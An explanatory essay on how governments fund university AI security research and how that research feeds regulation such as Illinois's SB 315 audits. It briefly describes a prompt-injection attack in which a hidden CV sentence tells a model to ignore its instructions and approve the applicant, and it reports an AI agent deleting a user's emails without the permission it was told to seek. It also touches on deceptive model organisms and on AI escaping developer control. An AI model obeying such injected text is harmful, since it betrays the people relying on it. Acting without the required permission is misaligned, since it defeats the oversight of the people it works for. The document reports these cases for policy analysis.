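# Public funding of AI security research at universities and its role in governance

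## What is AI security research, and how does public money reach it?

AI security research is the study of how to protect AI systems from attack, prevent people from misusing them, and make them behave reliably. Companies that build AI do some of this work in their own laboratories. Governments do some in their own institutes and also pay universities to do it, usually through research grants. University researchers normally publish their results, which makes them a public good in the economist's sense: many people can use the results at once, and nobody can easily exclude people who did not pay.

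### Three problems under one word

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do so. David C uses this case to explain an attack called prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in its design separates instructions from other text. David C therefore thinks engineers may never fully fix this weakness, and advises them to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds. Attacks on other kinds of AI work differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,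 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Researchers use the term adversarial robustness for how well a system keeps working as intended when someone tries to make it fail.

Misuse is a different problem because the system may work exactly as its makers built it. For example, a fraudster can use an AI tool to copy a young woman's voice, then phone her grandfather, pretend to be her and say she urgently needs money. The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025, which listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. The total also includes other scams, such as those that use fake videos to promote investments.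 AARP, an American association for older people, notes that many victims of fraud never report it.

AI systems sometimes fail without an attacker or a dishonest user. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to check with her before doing anything to her email. It had behaved well on a small test mailbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, attributes the failure to the size of the inbox, which was too large for the safeguards she had tested. Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend is called alignment.

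Many researchers would call the inbox example a safety problem and only the CV example a security problem. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by whether someone intends the harm. They use an example from computer networks to show that a protection against accidents can be useless against an attacker. If noise garbles a message, a checksum (a short number computed from the message) will reveal the damage. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key instead.

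AI security and AI safety are hard to separate in practice. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car has breached its security, and the resulting crash is a safety failure. Usage also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, covers criminal misuse and cyberattacks despite its title, while Qi and colleagues' *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points to the two fields' different goals and methods. American agencies have even left out opposite parts of the subject. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, excluded work on defending systems against adversaries from its call for research proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), whereas the NIST guide omits failures that involve no attacker.

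### How governments came to prefer "security"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and funds outside research. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) listed the risks he had in mind as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would continue to handle bias and freedom of speech. He added that the models themselves might also pose risks, even without a malicious user, and that the country must not ignore them.

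Kyle and outside observers disagree about how much changed. In the UK government's press release announcing the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", though AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the name as a better fit for priorities the staff had always had. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called the move a significant change of approach. AI Now, a research institute, saw the government turning towards defence and national security, citing AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

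AISI's later funding mostly supports what Kyle said about subject matter. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant fund under its new name in March 2025. The fund covered misuse and critical infrastructure, but also human oversight of AI systems that act on their own. A later programme, the Alignment Project, funds ways to reduce risks from misaligned AI systems, as the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* explains. This funding doesn't address AI Now's complaint, which was about the institute's partners.

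The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains part of NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists "demonstrable risks" for the centre to focus on, such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

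Part of the attraction of "security" is probably political. Almost everyone accepts that the state should protect the country, while "safety" had come to include disputes about bias and speech that Kyle clearly wanted to keep out of the institute. In government, "security" now covers much of AI safety research, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems whether or not an attacker is involved.

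### What it takes to study a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between simple processing units, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Engineers do not write the rules the finished model uses to turn a question into an answer, and they cannot read those rules directly from the weights. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Much of the remaining research is experimental. Researchers give a model an input, observe what it does, change something and try again.

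So a researcher needs a model to experiment on, and it matters a good deal what kind of access comes with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, a researcher can send the model questions and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
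- White-box access opens up the whole model, so that the researcher can trace the activity inside it and retrain it.

Black-box access is enough to show that an attack works, but it provides much weaker evidence that no attack will work, because a dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone looks inside the model or retrains it. Outsiders may also need access to things other than the model, such as training data, source code and internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, calls this "outside-the-box" access.

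The company that trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, generally decides who gets access and to what. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone can download their weights and study or modify them without asking permission.

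Experiments also use compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study a model. Researchers often measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips on which AI models run, so eight chips running for two days use 384 GPU-hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A security researcher can usually start from an existing model instead.

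The research also needs data, including collections of attacks to try, examples of harmful requests, and sometimes the text the model was trained on. It needs people to design the experiments and interpret the results. At a university, these are mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working under a professor.

### From a budget to a laboratory

Public research money starts with a legislature. In the United States, Congress sets NSF's budget each year. In Britain, ministers propose spending and Parliament approves it. In October 2026, for example, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The funding agency divides its money among programmes and publishes a call for proposals for each, which sets out the research it wants, who may apply and how it will choose.

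NSF's 2023 call on safe learning-enabled systems, meaning systems with parts that learn from data, gave applicants 15 pages. In four labelled sections, they had to describe the system's learning parts, explain in plain language what safety meant for the system as a whole, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and show how they would test that claim. A team working on a delivery robot, for example, would have to state how rare collisions would be and in what surroundings, and then produce evidence. If a proposal lacked one of these sections, NSF returned it without review.

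A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, handles each proposal that passes this check. Under the 2023 rules, the officer usually sought the views of three to ten outside experts, who judged whether the project would advance knowledge and benefit society. The officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation, and a division director acted on it. NSF aimed to do all this within six months. Applicants still had no money to spend until a separate grants officer issued the award, because only that officer could commit the agency's money.

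NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* still describes the same broad sequence, but the agency has loosened the outside review. Since late 2025, the minimum number of external reviewers has been two, according to guidance from Monmouth University. The University of Utah told its researchers that the changes would give programme officers more flexibility and speed up awards. NSF also has fewer people to do the work, with staffing down to 65 percent of its February 2025 level, according to Cobb (2026) in *Washington Update*.

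The award goes to the university, which applies on the professor's behalf and manages the money. The professor, now the project's "principal investigator", hires students and postdoctoral researchers and buys computing time on the university's machines or from a commercial provider. NSF requires a progress report every year, then a final report and a short public summary of the results when the project ends.

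Not all of the money reaches the research team. Salaries, travel and computing for the project are direct costs. The university also recovers part of what it spends on things its projects share, such as buildings, electricity, libraries, accounting and legal compliance, through indirect costs, or overhead. In the United States, a university usually agrees on a rate with the federal government and adds that percentage to most of a project's direct costs. At an illustrative rate of 50 percent on all direct costs, a grant of $800,000, the ceiling for smaller projects in the 2023 call, would leave about $533,000 for the research and $267,000 for the university. Over three years, the team would have about $178,000 a year. NSF set no special limit on overhead in that call, though some funders do.

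AISI's Challenge Fund works faster and keeps the researcher closer to the funder. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then develop a full application with an AISI "research sponsor". The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out a timetable in which a decision can follow within about ten weeks of the first submission. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, so the university has to cover the costs first.

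### Other ways of paying

With a grant, researchers propose the work, and the funder accepts that the results may disappoint. With a contract, the agency specifies a product, such as a testing tool or a set of measurements, and the contractor must deliver it. DARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research, often works in this more directed way, setting technical goals for a programme and choosing teams to pursue them. With a prize, the funder pays only for success, which protects taxpayers but means competitors must find money for the attempt.

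With computing credits, the funder gives researchers computer time or paid use of a company's model instead of money, as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) does in the United States. Credits do not cover a student's salary, so they are most useful to a group that already has staff. Governments can also hire scientists and do the research themselves. AISI and CAISI both test models with their own employees, who may be able to work with classified information that a university could not handle.

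A single budget can include nearly all of these. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of Britain's October 2026 Budget, lists the money for AISI alongside a healthcare prize, £80 million to buy research and development from British companies, and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for work on biological threats. A single programme can also combine several kinds of support. The Alignment Project offers grants, computing and mentoring from AISI's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. "Public funding" can also include a fair amount of company money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's fund of about £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

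### Research funding among the tools of governance

AI governance is the set of tools that governments and others use to steer how companies develop and use AI. Laws impose duties on companies and let the state punish those that break them. Standards describe agreed ways to do things such as secure a model or measure its errors, and are often voluntary. Testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in a model, preferably before its release. Auditors from outside a company check whether its practices match its claims and obligations. Liability rules make a company pay for harm it causes. Research funding pays for new knowledge and trains people, but it does not by itself oblige any company to act on the findings.

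Countries have developed these tools unevenly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

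## Why not leave AI security research to the companies that build AI?

The usual reason for governments to fund AI security research is that a company judges a study by what it will gain, while much of the study's value goes to rivals and to people who never bought the company's products. Companies do have a motive to do the research, since one whose product leaks customers' data can expect to lose customers. They also own the models and chips the research needs, and they employ many of the people who know how to do it.

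### Why a valuable study may find no buyer

Economists made this argument about research in general around 1960. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" appeared in 1959, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave a fuller theory. Arrow expected private companies to do too little research because it is risky and a company can keep only part of the value it creates. Charging for a finding also discourages people from using it, even though reuse costs almost nothing.

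In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits, and so does an inventor who then decides to test related metals. A patent law that made all of them pay the first tester would be too complicated to work. Selling the result privately is also difficult, because a buyer cannot tell what the information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. The tester could keep the result secret, but then nobody else could use it. Arrow thought underinvestment would be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

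Later data fit the theory. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it.

Suppose a study of prompt injection would cost 10 units. Once published, it would be worth 2 to each of ten AI companies and 30 to everyone else, mainly people whose data attackers would otherwise have stolen. Its total value would be 10 × 2 + 30 = 50, five times its cost, but no company would fund it alone because it would spend 10 to gain 2.

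The ten companies could split the cost. If each paid 1, each would gain 1 overall. But a company that refused to pay would gain 2, as long as the others went ahead without it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect this free-riding to leave safety underfunded among countries as well as companies.

Whether the study needs public funding depends on its cost and how much each company would gain from it. If the study cost 25, the companies would not fund it even if they cooperated perfectly, because together they would gain only 20, though it would still be worth 50 to society. If instead one company stood to gain 12 from the original study, it would pay the 10 itself, and a government grant would fund work that would have happened anyway.

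A government with many possible studies to fund also has to know when to stop. The standard rule is to add up what the next study would be worth to everybody who benefits, and to keep funding until that sum has fallen to the study's cost. In symbols, the stopping point is where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is the benefit to one person or company from one more unit of research (the marginal benefit), and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Suppose there are ten companies and each study costs 10. A second study would be worth 1 to each company and 12 in total to everyone else, which adds up to 22. A third would be worth 0.4 to each company and 5 in total to everyone else, which adds up to 9. The government should then fund the first two studies but not the third.

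The example assumes that somebody knows these values in advance and can express them in money. It also assumes that the study succeeds and that companies act on the findings, since most of the 30 depends on their doing so, and that raising 10 in tax costs the public only 10. The sum leaves out the harm that might result if attackers learn something from the published study, which would have to be subtracted.

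### Harm to outsiders, and products that buyers cannot judge

AI can harm people who never chose to use it. A grandfather who hears a copy of his granddaughter's voice on the phone is probably not a customer of the company that made the voice tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not include its full cost to society. Companies have the least reason to prevent harm that is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

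A company's position in the supply chain also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can then pay for extra safety training before they compete for customers.

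The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees bring in only part of what its safety work is worth. This underspending matters because the supplier's work improves every agency's chatbot, while an agency's own training improves only one. Tsoy's result is theoretical and covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks, where the gap between a company's losses and everyone else's could be much larger.

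Buyers could correct some of this by paying more for secure products, but they often can't tell which products are secure. A hospital comparing two AI assistants can see the prices and try some questions, but it can't tell how well either would withstand an attack that nobody has tried yet. A company that spends more on security may therefore be unable to charge more for it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes. It reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents. These doubts hurt the companies that sell agents, so those companies have some reason to pay for tests that customers will trust.

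### What companies already pay for

Some security work benefits the company that does it more than it costs. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique, but companies adopted it because it also made chatbots more helpful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving this kind of human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers, interpretability for 24 percent and robustness for 13 percent.

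They found no papers specifically on the safety of many AI systems interacting, and only one on "model organisms", models that researchers make deceptive in order to test remedies. They expected companies to keep neglecting both areas, along with attempts to build systems that are safe by design, based on whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, so it is better evidence of companies' incentives than of their current research.

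Companies have also pooled money for research. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined several philanthropic funders to create the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 applicants, that together received more than $5 million. Four were universities, among them the University of Illinois, which is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers. In June 2025 the institute that ran the fund announced its own closure, and the Forum took over the remaining money.

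So rivals can cooperate, but they have contributed little. The $10 million fund includes money from philanthropists. By comparison, Casper and Mindermann expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Free-riding could explain why the fund is so small, or companies may prefer to spend the money on their own staff, whose work they can direct and keep private.

A government could make free-riders pay for research without funding it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses requiring AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own. The insurer would want to reduce claims and could use the premiums to fund shared safety research, so no company could avoid contributing. The paper still describes public grants as essential for exploratory work.

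### Would public money replace private money?

If a university uses a grant to develop a defence that a company had planned to pay for, the company can spend the money it saves on something else, perhaps on making its models more capable. Economists call this crowding out. In the worst case, taxpayers spend more and the amount of security research stays the same.

Studies of other kinds of research give mixed answers on whether public funding crowds out private funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that when government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10 percent, privately funded research there rose by 5 to 6 percent. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would produce the same pattern, so Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research budgets to isolate the effect of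 public money. The result is encouraging, but it concerns government money for industries and companies, and university grants may work differently.

Evidence on universities is less favourable. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own inventions and reduced their demand for in-house research. Advances in abstract knowledge by themselves had little or no effect on companies, but people trained at universities made companies more innovative.

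This is a serious problem for the simple public-good argument, in which companies use published findings for free. If AI companies behave like the companies in that study, a grant may do more good by training doctoral students than through the papers they write. But less is lost when university research replaces company research if the university's work is public and the company would have kept its own secret.

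Extra funding can also go into higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of researchers responds slowly to demand, so a good part of any increase in American public funding raised the wages of existing researchers. AI security is a young field with few specialists, and a sudden increase in grants could well have the same effect. Training more people would ease the shortage, but a doctorate takes years.

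These objections are reasons to choose projects carefully, but they don't remove the basic case for public funding. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing research, considered several theoretical objections and still concluded that markets alone would invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge.

### Work that companies have little reason to fund

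Public funding is least likely to crowd out company research where a company would gain little from doing the work itself. General methods for testing models are one example. A good method helps every developer and gives none of them much of an advantage, so a company loses little by sharing it but also gains little by being the one that pays to develop it. Casper and Mindermann compare this sort of research to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information although they compete for orders.

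Companies also have little reason to publish negative results. If a laboratory spends six months on a defence and finds that it does not work, publishing the result mostly saves time for its competitors. In Arrow's account of research, nobody knows early on which approach will succeed, so it makes sense to try many and drop the poor ones as evidence comes in. That only works if researchers know what others have already tried.

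*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that AI companies have reason not to study, or not to publicise, harm from products they already sell, because the results could reduce sales or attract regulation. It cites lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Companies would be similarly reluctant to study harm to people who are not their customers, such as the targets of voice-cloning fraud. A public funder has no sales to lose, though universities can have their own reasons to avoid upsetting companies.

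DARPA, NSF and CAISI jointly run the American AI Forge programme for university-led teams. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research guide, states that national security needs AI that can work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise it and pass strict certification. It describes these problems as underfunded because they lack "immediate commercial payoff". The programme is meant to complement companies' work without duplicating it.

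That justification is stronger for some parts of the programme than for others. One challenge is to stop an AI agent that works with files at several levels of secrecy from leaking information between levels. Few commercial customers handle classified files, so it is plausible that companies would see too little profit in solving this. Another challenge is to defend systems against attackers who probe them repeatedly and adapt, but any company selling AI agents would want to do that anyway. The programme's three main areas are control, interpretability and adversarial robustness, and companies were already publishing on the last two when Delaney and colleagues made their count.

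Eight frontier AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped settle the list of challenges. Their advice may help avoid duplication, since they know what their own staff are working on. They would also have an incentive to suggest problems they want someone else to pay to solve.

Universities are not necessarily the right place for research that companies will not do or do badly. A government could instead use its own scientists or pay a contractor. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, had become dissatisfied with explaining universities only as a remedy for market failure. He still thought universities and public laboratories were generally better for basic research, because they are much more used to publishing everything they find.

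Nelson also changed his mind about basic research. In 1959 he partly accepted the common view that researchers do it with little thought of practical use. He later concluded that most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields that exist to solve practical problems. AI security is one of those fields, so it is hard to separate "basic" work for governments from "applied" work for companies. A funder would do better to ask who would otherwise pay for each project.

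### How much should governments spend?

In principle, a government should fund research until the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost. Arrow doubted that anyone could calculate this for research, and suggested that the best a government could probably do was to look at past returns and spend more if they had been high. AI security research has a short history, and attacks that did not happen are hard to price, so most proposals start from something else.

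One approach is to reserve a fixed share of AI research and development budgets for safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal that Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A fixed share is easy to understand and makes safety spending grow with the industry, but there is no particular reason to expect benefits to equal costs at a third.

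Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised a safety project 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", over four years. Such a promise covers a shrinking share of a company's total compute as the company buys more chips.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for faster growth in both public and private investment because spending on AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety, but it does not recommend an amount. Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Part of the problem, then, is that developers do not use what researchers already know, and more research funding would not fix that.

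In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people would pay to avoid dying. Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies $10 million for a whole life. The $100,000 is a little more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that amount over 20 years comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

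The amount depends heavily on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same arithmetic would justify about 0.5 percent. Jones's full model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases considered, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. The figure covers every way of reducing the risk, not just research.

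Gan asks whether a frontier company that has to do more safety research should take the chips from serving customers or from research into more capable models. In Gan's model, one company's AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. By default, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The risk is that humans permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that a powerful AI model is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, so it helps most when done early.

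A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than about 2.1 months' worth of service, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay represents the possibility that a rival will overtake the company.

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, while taking it from customers does not. Halving that research's share of compute cuts its speed by only about 29 percent. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens exposure to risk at each level of capability. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research finishes.

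Gan's main result is that which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends on how many of those chips customers could use afterwards. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute, they benefit from finishing early and lose less by giving up some service now. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. When customers supply the compute and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting probability is lower. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers either result by less than one percentage point.

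The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as a scenario. Who should pay also depends on how the company actually uses its compute. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the default plan. With the company's figures, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it freed.

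A company could follow Gan's advice without a university receiving anything, because the model covers only how a company divides its own chips. Companies could also meet the one-third target by hiring more of their own researchers, and Jones's 1 percent could go to vaccines or better locks on data centres. To set a budget for university grants, a government would have to know how much harm one more project would prevent beyond what companies would have prevented anyway, and none of these proposals estimates this.

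## How does publicly funded research support regulation, and can it stand in for it?

Publicly funded research supports regulation mainly by supplying measurements and training people to use them. Regulators can enforce a rule only if somebody can tell when a company has broken it. But research can't replace a legal duty. A university team may find a reliable way to detect a dangerous model, but a company can ignore it unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires the company to act. How much harm a research grant prevents therefore depends partly on whether anyone has to use the results.

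### From a finding to a rule

Research on the danger that an AI model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, for example, might begin with an experiment in which a model breaks into a practice computer network without help. One success is weak evidence of what the next model can do, so researchers need a measurement that others can repeat. A common method is to collect many hacking tasks, record how long each takes a human expert, and work out the longest tasks, in human time, that the model can usually complete alone. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) cites evaluations by national AI institutes that found this length was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. A few months earlier, the estimated doubling time had been eight months.

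A measurement alone can't determine how much is too much, so a standard has to set a threshold. For example, it might require extra safeguards once a model can complete tasks that take an expert a full working week. The standard also has to fix the test conditions, such as how much compute the tester may use, because the same model scores higher with more compute. A legislature or regulator can then make the standard a legal duty, with a penalty for companies that ignore it. Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to run the test, or at least check the company's own results.

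University research contributes most directly to the finding and the measurement, and universities train many of the people who could do the checking. Researchers can also advise on a threshold, but choosing one is partly political because it depends on how much risk the public will accept and what it will give up to avoid more.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.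 The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, but the developer chooses them. One company could set its hacking threshold at tasks that take an expert a day and another at tasks that take a month, and both could comply.

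Each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

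So the audit mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, and the auditor does not have to decide whether they are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would go further by having licensed organisations judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X (*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). Auditors would then need much more from research, because they can't judge a safeguard adequate without good evidence of how dangerous the model is.

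### The tests and auditors Illinois will need

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for frontier AI. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for such audits. An early standard, AEF-1, covers how evaluators should work, for example that they should disclose conflicts of interest and limits on their access. Institutions have begun to share tests of hacking ability, but the Paris Peace Forum reports that these rely largely on simplified exercises that models soon master, and that there is no agreement on what counts as adequate evidence.

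Some audits can still begin. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and cites an early example, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Illinois auditors could probably do something similar, such as checking that a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and that a senior employee saw the results before release.

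The top two levels are not yet feasible. One obstacle is that an auditor can rule out deception only by knowing that no evidence is missing, and a company could hide a whole training run or switch off a safeguard after the auditor leaves. Methods that account for all of a company's compute are one possible remedy, because a secret training run would show up as a gap. The paper recommends that governments, philanthropists and AI companies fund research on such methods, and university grants could cover part of it.

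Audits also go out of date. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold between annual audits. An auditor could correctly find in January that a company's model was below its threshold, and the company could release a much more capable model in June.

There is also a shortage of auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, argued that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is a slight exaggeration, since METR, Apollo and a few others already do related work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start left roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. A doctorate takes much longer, so grants for new students will not produce auditors in time for the first round of audits.

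Past grants may help more, by having supported people who could become auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving extra training to professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills auditors need and might welcome the income. Without these academics, it may be hard to find enough auditors who have no stake in the AI companies, because many leading experts own shares in them.

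Auditors' fees create another conflict of interest. In other industries, regulators often worry when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI audit firm with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each, and there are few frontier companies. Illinois forbids financial interests between the company and its auditor, and payments that depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new laws on AI auditors, has raised the same concern about evaluators' contracts.

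### How California and New York differ

Illinois borrowed much of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Advocates wanted the two earlier laws to require outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

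| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. Without an audit, a state depends mostly on what companies publish or report and what their employees reveal.

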